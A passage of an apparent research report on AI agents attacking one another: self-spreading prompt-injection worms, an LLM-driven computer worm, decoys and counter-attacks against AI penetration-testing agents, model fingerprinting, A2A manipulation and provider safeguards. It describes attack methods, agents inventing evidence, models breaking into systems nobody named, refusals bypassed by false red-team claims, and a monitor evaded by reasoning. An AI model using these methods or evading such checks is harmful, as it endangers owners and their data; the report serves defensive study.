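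The tests differ in several ways that might explain why a warning gave near-total immunity in *Mind Viruses* but not against AgentWorm. The *Mind Viruses* warning described ideas that spread from agent to agent, whereas none of the OpenClaw warnings mentioned spreading. The models were also different. And AgentWorm's add-on bypassed the conversation, where a warning is most useful. Once its instructions were in the configuration file, the agent read them alongside the warning, with nothing to show which came from its owner. But direct messages alone succeeded 35% of the time against the strictest warning, so the add-on is only part of the explanation. To settle the matter, someone would have to test the same warning against both attacks.

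Software controls were more dependable. A sandbox, which confines the agent's tools to a temporary area and discards the changes afterwards, reduced infections to zero. The agent could still agree to change its configuration, but the change never reached the real file. Restricting the commands an agent could run blocked the harmful ones, but agents still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% before the restriction.

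Few owners seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none turned it on. But published files may not be typical of the settings on the 40,000 or more agents in use.

### One message on Microsoft's internal platform

Agents in these experiments usually began with little or no history. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents had already spent weeks posting in forums, exchanging messages and trading. Each agent represented a person and could access that person's private data. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models.

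In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to send back its owner's wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group received the message and gave up private data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, at the owners' expense.

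The worm did not need to change any agent's configuration because every agent forwarded it immediately. The attacker chose only the first target, and the agents picked the rest. The victims therefore made one of the five decisions in an attack, the choice of target, although picking a name from a directory takes little judgment.

The test shows that such a worm can work on a live platform, but not how often, because the post gives no success rate and doesn't say how many other messages failed. If each agent had only a 55% chance of complying, six in a row would comply less than 3% of the time. Such a run would be less surprising if many other messages had failed.

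False claims spread on the platform even without an instruction to pass them on. The researchers got one agent to post an accusation of suspicious behavior against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. In another test, an agent that received the attacker's request rewrote it as a friendly questionnaire and sent it to the target. The questionnaire contained no trace of the attacker, so an investigator who looked only at the target's messages would blame the wrong agent.

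Caution spread in the same way. After the attacks started a discussion, one agent's statement about privacy became a top post, and other agents echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. Similarly, warned agents in the chain talked infected ones into cleaning their files. Even so, Microsoft Research recommends limits on how many times and how fast agents can forward a message, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, and records of where each message came from.

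### The worm that does not persuade anyone

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a quite different combination of AI and self-copying. A team led from the University of Toronto built a worm that is itself an agent and breaks into ordinary computers. Older worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they used stopped them. The Toronto worm examines each machine and uses a language model to work out an attack that suits it.

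The worm uses an open model that fits on a single graphics processor. When it takes over a machine with such a processor, it installs a copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that model. The worm therefore doesn't depend on an AI company that could cut off its access, and the attacker doesn't pay for the computing.

Guan and colleagues released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, each with a common weakness they had planted. After seven days without human help, it had gained extensive control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 (62% of the network). The longest line of copies had seven generations. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

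Every machine had a known kind of weakness, so these figures do not show how the worm would do on a well-defended network. The researchers also left out features that would have helped it avoid detection, and they have kept the code private. The experiment is still the clearest case so far of software that chooses its next target, finds a way in and uses its success to attack again. But the worm attacks computers whether or not they run an AI system, so by itself it is not an example of one AI attacking another.

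The carriers in these cases are easy to confuse, because people call all of them worms or viruses.

| Case | What carries the infection | How it reaches the next victim | Furthest measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain | Text, usually in an agent's identity file | One agent persuades another to copy it | 20 hops, with 20 conversations at each |
| Zhang and colleagues | Instructions in a configuration file | A message, a web page or an add-on | 5 hops, the most they tested |
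| Microsoft Research | A forwarded message | Agents obey it and send it on | 6 agents, then round again |
| Guan and colleagues | A program that uses a language model | It breaks in and copies itself | 7 generations |

A warning in the system prompt would not help against the Toronto worm, because the worm can spread without any agent on the victim's side following an instruction. The usual computer protections apply instead, such as fixing known flaws quickly and separating parts of the network. Those protections would not stop a message that agents are persuaded to pass on through channels they are allowed to use.

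### When an attacker would need a mind virus

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but currently limited threat, partly because attackers have easier options. On a forum like Moltbook, someone who wants every agent to see a text can post it many times. In a coding team on a shared computer, an attacker who controls one agent may already control the whole machine. A text that works is also hard to find, and it may fail on other models.

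An attacker has more reason to use a self-spreading instruction when the valuable agent is out of reach. Suppose the shop's assistant can change prices, but a second agent, which no customer can contact, pays the suppliers. A customer who wants money from the shop would have to get an instruction through the assistant to the paying agent. In a large company there might be several agents in between, and an instruction that stops working when agents restate it in their own words would probably fail before it reached the paying agent.

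An established infection would also be hard to remove. If the owner resets one agent, neighbours that still carry the text can infect it again. The owner would have to clean most of the infected agents at the same time or make the cleaned ones immune.

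## Attack agents that can themselves be attacked

In the outbreaks described above, agents came to harm by reading text that somebody else controlled. An agent built to break into computers reads such text at every step. Suppose someone sends one against the online shop's website. The agent plans each move by reading the pages, error messages and files that the shop's server returns, and the shop's owner controls what those contain. The agent also has a terminal, a key to a paid AI service and perhaps passwords from earlier jobs. If the owner can mislead the agent, she may be able to steal the key and passwords, or take over the terminal or the computer the agent runs on. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) therefore calls such an agent "a viable attack surface for defenders".

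Honest users face the same danger. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and many testers now use these agents. An intruder who already controls the system under test could attack the tester through the agent.

### Mantis and the first counter-attacks

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) proposed using prompt injection as a defence. Its system, Mantis, sets up decoys next to a server's real services, such as a file server that lets anyone log in. Once a visitor exploits a decoy, Mantis hides an instruction in the decoy's reply where a person at a screen would not see it. In its active mode, Mantis tries to get the attacking agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. In its passive mode, Mantis draws the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, which wastes the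 agent's time and runs up the attacker's bill for the model.

The researchers tested three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three easy practice machines. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the machines in 60% to 100% of runs. With it, they broke in in under 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95%. The researchers also noted that hacking back raises legal and ethical problems, and that a careful attacker could limit its effect by running the agent in a strict sandbox.

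In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested injections on CAI, an open-source attack agent from Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works. They had a web server send the agent 14 kinds of injection, ten times each. Of the 140 attempts, 128 worked with the agent's protections off, in about 20 seconds on average, and none worked with new protections on. But at least one of the new filters looked for wording from the test attacks. A perfect score against known attacks can be weak evidence of security, as Nasr and colleagues later showed with 12 other defences. In 2026, another team took control of CAI without injection.

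### The study of 12 attack agents

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents. Unlike the public tools for testing AI models, these agents attack ordinary computer systems. The researchers work at Cracken, which sells its own platform for this kind of testing.

In their threat model, the adversary controls only the system that the agent is attacking. He wants to get into the operator's computer, but doesn't know who the operator is or which agent is running. The researchers kept each agent's default settings, except that they switched on optional sandboxes and guardrails and assumed the operator had changed any default passwords. They also assumed that nobody approves the agent's steps. According to the paper, none of the 12 agents has an approval step, although its feature list shows an optional one for an agent called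 RedAmon.

The harness of such an agent has two main parts, an orchestrator and a worker. The orchestrator runs the loop, calls the model and stores keys and records. The worker carries out the commands, usually inside a container, a closed-off software environment on the operator's computer. The worker is normally the only part that interacts with the target.

Pasquini and colleagues found that current models mostly recognise injected instructions, so they planted none. Instead, they built decoy servers offering a harmless-looking program that seemed necessary for the agent's task. The agents examined the program, saw nothing wrong and ran it, which gave the decoy's owner control of the worker.

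This worked in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%), with six models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the other four runs, the model refused to start the job. The figure is weaker evidence about the 12 agents than it seems, because the researchers rebuilt ten of them in a common harness and tested those versions, with one run for each combination of agent, model and decoy. The target also contained nothing but the decoy, whereas on a real server an agent might find a genuine weakness first and never touch the planted program.

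What the adversary could do next depended on ordinary software weaknesses.

| Weakness | What the adversary gained | Systems, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs a planted program | Control of the worker | 12 |
| Nothing effective limits what the worker does | A base for attacking other people | 12 |
| The worker can reach secrets | Keys to AI services, and usually more | 11 |
| The worker can change things that survive a reset | Lasting control | 10, and 1 less reliably |
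| There is no sandbox, or it has a way out | Access to the operator's computer or its network | 10 |

Three of the agents had no sandbox, so whoever controlled the worker already controlled the computer. The adversary could escape the sandbox in seven of the other nine. In some, the worker and the orchestrator shared folders or a network, which the adversary could use to reach the orchestrator. In others, the container had more privileges than it needed. Some scanning tools require low-level network access, which containers normally lack, and developers had often granted far more than that.

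The paper counts eight systems in which the adversary could run any code on the operator's computer, but its summary table appears to mark nine. The extra one is probably PentestGPT, since the paper describes no escape from its sandbox.

Seven of the agents had guardrails, such as RedAmon's list of about 150 sensitive web domains that it must not attack. All of them failed because they checked only the commands that the model requested. An adversary in control of the worker can give it commands directly. These commands do not appear in the agent's normal interface, so the operator would have to read the worker's raw logs to notice them.

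### Whether current attackers fall for it

Whether an attack agent can itself be attacked depends on the trick used. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a decoy that adapts its replies to the agent and eventually tries to get the agent to reveal its own key for an AI service. They tested eight attack agents with two models each, three times per pairing. The decoy captured a key in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%), all against the agents CAI or PentestAgent. With the decoy in place, the agents broke into the real part of the application in 79.2% of runs, compared with 95.8% without it.

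Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a key and refused. But three of the agents ran only on Claude and the other five only on DeepSeek models, so the test can't show whether CAI would have been safe with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 gave up no keys to this decoy, but it ran the planted program in all 30 of its runs in the study by Pasquini and colleagues, so the refusals don't show that Claude is hard to fool in general.

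Decoys can also mislead an agent without attacking it. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a model read a web application's code and plan decoys to suit it. When a visitor used a decoy or a planted password, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack agent that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, broke into 20 without it and none with it, although nine of its 40 runs against the decoys were invalid.

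The agents had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts. ARTEX still reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in five of those reports it correctly labelled something else as a decoy. In about half of its runs against the decoys, its attack worked, but only on the decoy copy. Most of the protection therefore came from diverting the attacker rather than from making the attack fail.

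### Risk in both directions

An agent that attacks another system thus gives its target a way to attack back, and autonomy adds to the attacker's risk. A person at the keyboard might have refused to run a stranger's program, although nobody has tried the same decoys on people. In the study of 12 agents, the only check was the model's own inspection of the planted program, and the program passed every time.

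The risk also grows with the number of targets an agent attacks, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries. Software can attack many targets, as hackerbot-claw did. Suppose that one target in a hundred has a trap as effective as the planted program. An agent then has about a 9% chance of falling into at least one trap if it attacks ten targets, and about a 63% chance if it attacks a hundred. Nobody has measured how common such traps are. Ordinary decoys, which only record what an attacker does, are not rare. A census cited in *Rouxii*, a study of attackers that look for decoys, estimates that about one in five apparent industrial control systems on the internet are decoys or otherwise anomalous.

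A target can also learn what is attacking it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built services that require some written text, such as a record of a change, before they release anything valuable. They identified the attacker's model from this text about 90% of the time, choosing among 15 candidates. They also identified the harness, out of four, in 92% of runs, using signs such as how long the agent waited for a reply. Agents told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing. A defender could use this to follow one attacker across several incidents, or to choose a trap that suits the agent.

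Pasquini and colleagues say that methods for taking over an attacker's machine are not generally applicable because they can amount to hacking back. The machine may also belong to someone else. The man who used Claude and Codex against at least 14 companies ran his Claude setup on servers he had taken over, so a counter-attack could have hit another of his victims. Law-abiding defenders are therefore more likely to waste an attacker's time, feed it false information or identify it. Criminals whose servers come under attack have less reason to limit themselves to these responses.

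### How much isolation helps

An attacker can reduce the risk by building the agent so that the other side gains little from fooling the model. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* recommends treating the worker as if an enemy already controlled it. Its main repairs are:

- Keep all keys and passwords out of the worker.
- Put the orchestrator on a separate network, and move files through one controlled channel instead of shared folders.
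- Run the few tools that need special privileges in their own containers, which accept only a narrow set of requests.
- Send all traffic through a filter outside the worker that only the user can change.
- Carry as little memory as possible from one job to the next.

The best evidence for this comes from Strix, which was in both tests of counter-attacks. In one, Strix ran the planted program like the other agents, but the researchers found no reliable way to steal its secrets, keep control after a reset or reach the operator's computer. In the *AgentTrap* tests, Strix kept the key outside the sandbox where its attack tools ran, so it could not have given the key away even if the model had agreed to. It lost no keys in six runs, while CAI lost five in six runs with the same two DeepSeek models. That comparison alone would be weak evidence, because two other agents also lost none on those models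 and the paper doesn't explain why. But Strix's protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment, and two separate teams found that its keys were out of reach.

Nobody has tested the complete design. Even if it works, an adversary who controls the worker could use it to attack any address the filter allows. False entries in the agent's memory are another open problem, and erasing the memory would make the agent less effective, since PIMiner attacked much more successfully with its memory than without.

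Handling untrusted text separately is less dependable. *PromptArmor* (2025) has a second model find and remove injected instructions before the agent reads the text, and reports that even a model vulnerable to injection can do this accurately. That should help against attacks like those of Mantis. It would not have stopped the planted program, which came with no injected instructions. Labelling the text is weaker still. CAI already marked replies from outside servers as data, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning thought the model treated the label as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

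Isolation doesn't protect the attacker from false information either. ARTEX was on a closed-off network when it reported the fake secrets. An easier remedy is to tell the agent what decoys look like. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gave an attack agent descriptions of the telltale signs of three public decoy programs. The agent then identified 97% of the decoys, compared with 19% without the descriptions, and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Both versions of the agent saw the signs about equally often, but the one without descriptions rarely took them as evidence of a trap.

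The test used known decoys, so it does not show that an agent would recognise ones designed for a single application, like those that fooled ARTEX. An agent that does recognise a decoy can attack it. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws that let an attacker disable one of the three decoy programs while its ports still appeared open, and make another give out false data.

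## The target, the way in and the rehearsal an attacking agent needs

In most cases so far, people or a benchmark provided the attacker with a target, a way to reach it, somewhere to practise and feedback on whether each attempt worked. An agent attacking another agent on its own would have to find all four. Targets and ways to reach them are fairly easy to find. How well the agent can practise depends on how closely it can copy the target, and how well it can judge its attempts depends mostly on its goal.

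### Finding an agent to attack

Software can find some agents the way it finds web servers, by checking a very large number of addresses. *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes how Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page. On 31 January 2026 it found 21,639 copies of OpenClaw that anyone could reach, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required an access token, so finding an agent did not guarantee access to it.

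Somebody is already searching for AI systems. Between 10 March and 13 April 2026, a decoy server received 52 requests mentioning names such as OpenClaw, Claude or OpenAI, according to records published by the SANS Internet Storm Center. The requests don't show whether a person, a simple script or an AI sent them.

An attacker can find some other agents through files their owners publish. In April 2025 Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. The owner of an A2A agent can publish an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that describes the agent's skills, how to contact it and what login it requires. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards. An attacker could repeat the search but would find few targets.

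Tools are easier to find than agents. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and registries list more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP servers, according to *Exposed by Design* (2026). Of the servers audited, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common login standard, though some may have had another kind of login. The audit also found 687 tools that would run commands on the server with no access control. An attacker can use such a tool directly, without having to deceive an agent, so this is an ordinary break-in.

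An attacker with a website can also wait for agents to visit, but must then tell them apart from people. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 products and found that only seven published stable identifiers that a website could check. However, agents type, scroll and move the mouse differently from people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) used those differences to recognise all seven browsing agents in a test and to tell them from each other. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, caught one of these seven agents.

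People chose the target in nearly every case described in this report. CodeWall's agent suggested McKinsey, but people made the decision. The clearest exception is AISI's hacking test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol broke into another agent's account and Mythos 5 aimed an injection at coding assistants, although nobody had named either target. Owners can keep a private agent out of an attacking agent's search for targets by putting it behind a login or on a closed network, but a shop can't do that with an assistant that serves the public.

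### Identifying the model and its tools

Many attacks work on one model and fail on another, so an attacker benefits from knowing which model it faces. It also needs that information to build a copy to practice on.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified models from their replies to eight prepared questions, with a reported accuracy of over 95% among 42 model versions. The method did much worse when *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested it on 12 models given 18 different sets of standing instructions. In that test, LLMmap picked the right model from 27 candidates 36.6% of the time.

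Li and colleagues' own method identified the correct model 80.6% of the time, and the correct model was among its top three guesses 90.3% of the time. The method first sends the service and each candidate model the same question about the service's subject, then compares their replies. Next it gives the candidates the first part of the service's reply and checks which continuation is most like the rest. Finally it sends the service and the candidates a follow-up question. Accuracy was 56% to 66% with one starting question and 80.6% with three.

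Three starting questions require only six messages to the target, and the whole process costs about $0.044 per target. The messages also look like normal use. Two filters for prompt injections and jailbreaks flagged none of the 48 starting questions tested, while one of them flagged four of the eight questions in *LLMmap*.

Li and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and their candidates included no Claude or GPT-5 model. The accuracy figure also applies only when the right model is on the list. The method can return no answer when two candidates score almost equally, but this also rejects some correct answers. Identification would be less reliable if a service switched between models during a conversation.

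A website can identify a visiting agent's model from its clicks, scrolling and timing, without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents running on 14 models. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that penalises both missed and false identifications. The average F1 over all models and tasks was 0.75 for complete visits and 0.27 after the first ten recorded events. The highest score was 0.96, for the most recognisable model on one of four sets of tasks.

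The result also depends on the harness. A classifier trained on agents in one harness did little better than chance on agents in another, but training on both restored most of its accuracy. Random delays between an agent's actions confused the classifier until Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained it on delayed visits.

An attacker can learn little about an agent's tools from the name of its model, but an Agent Card lists the agent's skills. Open-source projects also often publish their agents' instructions and settings, which may explain how hackerbot-claw's texts mentioned particular rules at Datadog. An attacker can also ask the agent what tools it has, which worked in a demonstration described below.

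OpenAI told GPT-Red how the vending machine's agent worked, and PIMiner received the name of each target model. Neither test shows that an attacker could find out such information without help, but the identification studies suggest that it often could. No defence in those studies prevents identification for long, so owners are safer if they assume that attackers know the model.

### Channels the target reads

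The attacker also needs a channel, meaning any place where it can put text that the target will read. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, points out that malicious instructions can reach Google's office assistant through its data or tools, possibly without the user typing anything. Channels differ in who can write to them and what the attacker learns from using them.

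| Channel | Who can write to it | What the attacker may see | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone with a website or access to a comment box | The visit, if the attacker runs the site | The right agent may never visit |
| File | Anyone who can upload or propose a file | A public comment or log, or nothing | The agent may not open it |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | A reply, or nothing | Filters may remove it |
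| Message from another agent | Any agent the target will talk to | A reply to each message | The two agents must first connect |

During training, OpenAI's software chose where GPT-Red's injections would go. Hackerbot-claw created its own channel at the ambient-code project by submitting an altered instruction file, which the pipeline loaded. The maintainers could have closed this channel by always loading their own copy of the file, but nobody can close every channel to an agent whose job is to read other people's text, such as product reviews or job applications.

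### Google's survey of the public web

In April 2026 Google published a survey of prompt injections on ordinary web pages. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. Most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model pick out the suspicious ones and then checked the results by hand.

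Many of the injections were harmless. Some told AI assistants to change their tone, and others asked them to add useful context to a summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. A few site owners wanted to keep AI readers away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading.

A small number of pages tried to steal data, and others tried to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought these attempts were unsophisticated and that most came from individuals experimenting or playing pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

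The survey contains little evidence that AI systems wrote these injections and none that they adapted them to a target's responses. The only hint of AI authorship is an elaborate piece of marketing text that Google thought an automated tool had produced, but such a tool could be using fixed templates. Google forecasts that web injection attacks will increase, partly because criminals have begun to automate their work with agents, but this forecast is not a finding of the survey.

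The survey would probably have missed a sophisticated AI attacker. It searched for familiar phrases in an archive that leaves out most social media, and a monthly copy of a page doesn't show how its author arrived at the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues also warn that a website could recognise its visitors and show an injection only to agents running on a particular model. The archive would then store a harmless page. The survey is therefore good evidence that crude injections exist on public websites, but weak evidence about whether AI attackers are active there.

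### One agent misleading another over A2A

Direct messages suit an adaptive attacker best, because the target answers each one. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated such an attack with two agents connected over A2A. One was a financial assistant with access to a customer's investments. The other, a research assistant, was supposed to supply market news but was working for an attacker.

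In both tests, the customer asked for news and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which sent extra messages of its own before answering. In the first test, it asked what looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed the customer's earlier conversation, its own instructions and a list of its tools. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares the customer had not ordered. In a normal chat window, the customer would probably have seen only the news summary.

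Unit 42 built and connected both agents. It published no success rate and had not seen criminals use the attack. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible and that one conversation can give an attacker both a channel and the details of the target's tools, but it does not show how well current agents would resist.

The attacker's agent would also need the target to connect to it. A2A doesn't specify how agents find each other, so the address may come from the user, a registry or the owner's settings. An attacker could publish an Agent Card written to make other agents choose the attacker's agent. The card's text would also give the attacker a way to reach the target, because an agent looking for help reads it before the two exchange a message.

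Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had language models check cards for such manipulation. When the researchers added attacks to real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. On artificial cards, the share caught ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models, so this defence depends heavily on the model used.

Few agents use A2A, which limits the danger for now. Only six of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* supported it, and all six were business platforms. Palo Alto Networks recommends that a person approve sensitive actions through a separate screen or notification that the model can't influence. This would have stopped the share purchase if the customer had read the approval request. The company also recommends ending a conversation that drifts from the user's original request.

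### Somewhere to rehearse

An attacker that practises in private can make its mistakes where the target's owner won't notice them. GPT-Red and PIMiner both practised under better conditions than an outsider would normally have.

| Attacker | Practice | Sees what the target does | Learns whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red and the vending machine | Many messages in a simulation | Yes | Yes, from the tool calls |
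| PIMiner, building its library | Up to 10 tries per case | Yes | Yes |
| PIMiner, final tests | Up to 10 tries per case | Only the final output | Yes, the benchmark reports it |
| Outsider with only the live agent | Every try is a real attack | Only the final reply, if any | Often not |
| Outsider with a copy | As much as the attacker can pay for | Yes | Yes, on the copy |

PIMiner built its library on 40 cases with each of four models. At ten tries per case, that is at most 1,600 tries, far fewer than the 10,000 or so that Wang and colleagues give as an example for methods that train an attacker model. That many attacks on one live system would still be conspicuous. Even ten tries are risky. If each has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 65%.

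Practice helps an attacker even on new cases. PIMiner had practised on GPT-5-nano, but not on the cases in the InjecAgent benchmark. It succeeded against that model in all 30 of those cases, while PAIR, which had no such practice, had a 1% success rate. But Wang and colleagues took PAIR's result from another study, so different test conditions may explain some of the gap.

Wang and colleagues argue that outsiders can build realistic copies because the harnesses of several popular agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, are open source. An attacker would install the harness, connect it to the model it thinks the target uses, and add similar tools. An agent would be especially easy to copy if its project publishes its instructions and pipeline. The shop's assistant would be harder to copy because the attacker would have to guess the owner's instructions, filters and access rules.

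GPT-Red's practice in a simulation carried over to the real vending machine, but OpenAI had supplied that simulation. Nobody has published a test in which an agent identified an unknown target, built its own copy and then attacked the original. Such a test would show how much accuracy an attacker loses when it has to build the simulation itself.

Owners can make it harder for an attacker to practice on the live agent by limiting how many messages a stranger can send and by investigating repeated failures. They cannot prevent an attacker from practicing on a copy, but they can test the exact system before an outsider has built a rough copy of it.

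### Knowing whether the attack worked

The basic loop depends on a judge to decide whether each attempt succeeded. GPT-Red and PIMiner received these results, but an outside attacker has no access to the target's records.

For some goals, the result is visible from outside. A customer can see that the mug now costs $1. At awesome-go, the stolen token arrived at the attacker's server. The research assistant in Unit 42's first test received the stolen information as replies, so it had a good sign of success. In the second test, the purchase appeared in the financial assistant's log, which a real attacker could not have read.

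With other goals, the attacker may never find out whether the attack worked, as when an injected email tells an assistant to mark a deadline reminder as read. Hiding the attack from the user can also hide its success from the attacker. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues rewarded attacks that the agent's final reply did not reveal to the user, but an attacker who sees only that reply can't tell whether such an attack worked.

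The attacker could ask a language model to guess from the reply whether an attack worked, but this is unreliable when few attacks succeed. Suppose that 5% of attacks work, and that the model recognises 90% of the successes but mistakes 10% of the failures for successes. Out of 1,000 attacks, it would report 45 real successes and 95 false ones. Only about a third of the reported successes would be real, so an attacker that learned from them would mostly be copying failed attacks.

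An attacking agent working alone would do best to choose goals whose results it can see, such as a changed price or data sent to an address it controls. The target's owner can allow it to connect only to approved addresses, so that an outsider can't easily receive the stolen data or a signal that the theft worked. This restriction doesn't help when the result has to be public, as a price does.

### What the target is allowed to do

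An attacker who meets all four requirements gains only what the target can do or reveal. Unit 42's financial assistant could buy shares without asking the customer, so deceiving it cost the customer money. An assistant that could only read out news would have been much less useful to the attacker. The vending machine's agent could not set a price below $0.50, which limited the loss on each item.

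Two defences affect several of the requirements at once. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Sender authentication uses ordinary software to check who sent a message, so the model doesn't have to assess claims of authority.

| | Least privilege | Sender authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying the target | Leaves fewer tools to discover but doesn't hide the agent | Stops strangers questioning an agent meant for known users |
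| Channel | Removes sources the task doesn't need | Blocks messages from unknown or disguised senders, but not text on web pages |
| Rehearsal | Little effect | Prevents it on a private live agent, but not on a copy |
| Knowing whether it worked | Can block connections that would carry a signal out | Denies strangers a reply from a private agent |
| Value of success | Limits the damage | Stops a stranger using the owner's rights by claiming to be her |

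GPT-Red's fake administrator message would not have worked if the vending machine's software had checked the sender's account before allowing a price change. A shop whose assistant has to talk to strangers can add a similar check by making the price tool require the owner's login, even if someone has tricked the assistant.

Authentication can't establish that a known sender is honest. A2A lets owners sign their Agent Cards but doesn't require it, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or instructions meant to manipulate the reader. Someone who takes over a trusted company's website may also gain the trust that other agents place in it.

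The owner's login can be a weakness too. Suppose she logs in and asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's email, which contains an instruction to cut the price of the mug. If the assistant acts on the instruction, the price tool accepts the request because it comes from her session. To prevent this, the shop could turn off the price tool while the assistant reads outside text, or show the owner the item and its new price on a separate screen and wait for her approval.

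## The model, memory and budget an attacking agent needs to continue alone

An agent that has a target, a way in and somewhere to practise still needs a model that will carry out attacks and is good enough to succeed. To continue after its first attempt, it also needs a record of what it has learned, a way to pay for the model, and enough time before somebody stops it.

### A model that doesn't refuse

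Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, including requests to attack other systems. Panfilov and colleagues point out that earlier jailbreak studies therefore tended to use attackers with little safety training, such as Vicuna and Mixtral. Their own 22 attackers were all open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The team removed the refusals using only about 1,500 training examples, and the models kept their general abilities.

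| Attacker | Model behind it | Who can use that model |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mixtral | Anyone, since it is open-weight |
| 2026 jailbreak experiment | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B | Anyone, since both are open-weight |
| 2026 jailbreak experiment | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini | Any customer |
| PIMiner | Claude Opus 4.7, later also smaller Claude models | Any customer |
| Search for mind viruses | Kimi K2.5, then Claude Code for one goal | Anyone, then any customer |
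| Toronto worm | An open-weight model | Anyone |
| Hackerbot-claw | Claude Opus 4.5, by its own account | Any customer |
| GPT-Red | A model trained from GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| Agents in AISI's July test | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with cyber safeguards off | Approved testers |

Before GPT-Red, OpenAI also had models that would carry out attacks when instructed. Wallace and colleagues ran some early experiments with a "helpful-only" model, an internal version that follows instructions without the usual refusals.

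Commercial models are inconsistent about refusing to help with attacks. Claude models refused to write mind viruses, but the models in the study of 12 attack agents turned down only four of 180 jobs. The man who broke into at least 14 companies got past most of Claude's refusals by claiming to belong to a red team, a claim that a model has no good way to check.

When a model refuses, a person can reword the request or try another model. An agent working alone could do the same if its harness let it switch models. Otherwise one firm refusal ends the attack, as happened when DeepSeek-R1 recognised that it had obtained something harmful and stopped.

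### What providers do to block attackers

Providers use other safeguards in addition to refusals. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's generally released models come with classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs in real time. The classifiers block prohibited cyber activity such as writing malware or exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

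Some organisations get versions with weaker safeguards, including companies that test cyber abilities, some early-access partners, and partners with access to Mythos 5. After its models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic asked everyone who tests pre-release models with weaker safeguards to accept new conditions. The test should run without internet access by default, the prompt should name the permitted targets and actions, and the tester should confirm that the task has a solution. A monitor should end the run if the agent leaves the permitted scope. In August, Anthropic was still writing companion rules for Mythos 5 partners.

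Anthropic later checked whether its product safeguards would have stopped three of those break-ins. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode, which look for dangerous actions by an agent working unattended, would have blocked two. This is encouraging, but Anthropic tested its own safeguards on three cases it already knew about.

Another monitor, which read the agent's written reasoning after the event, missed the worst of the three because it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. An attacking agent may also convince itself that it has permission, so it is safer for a monitor to check what the agent does than to accept its explanation.

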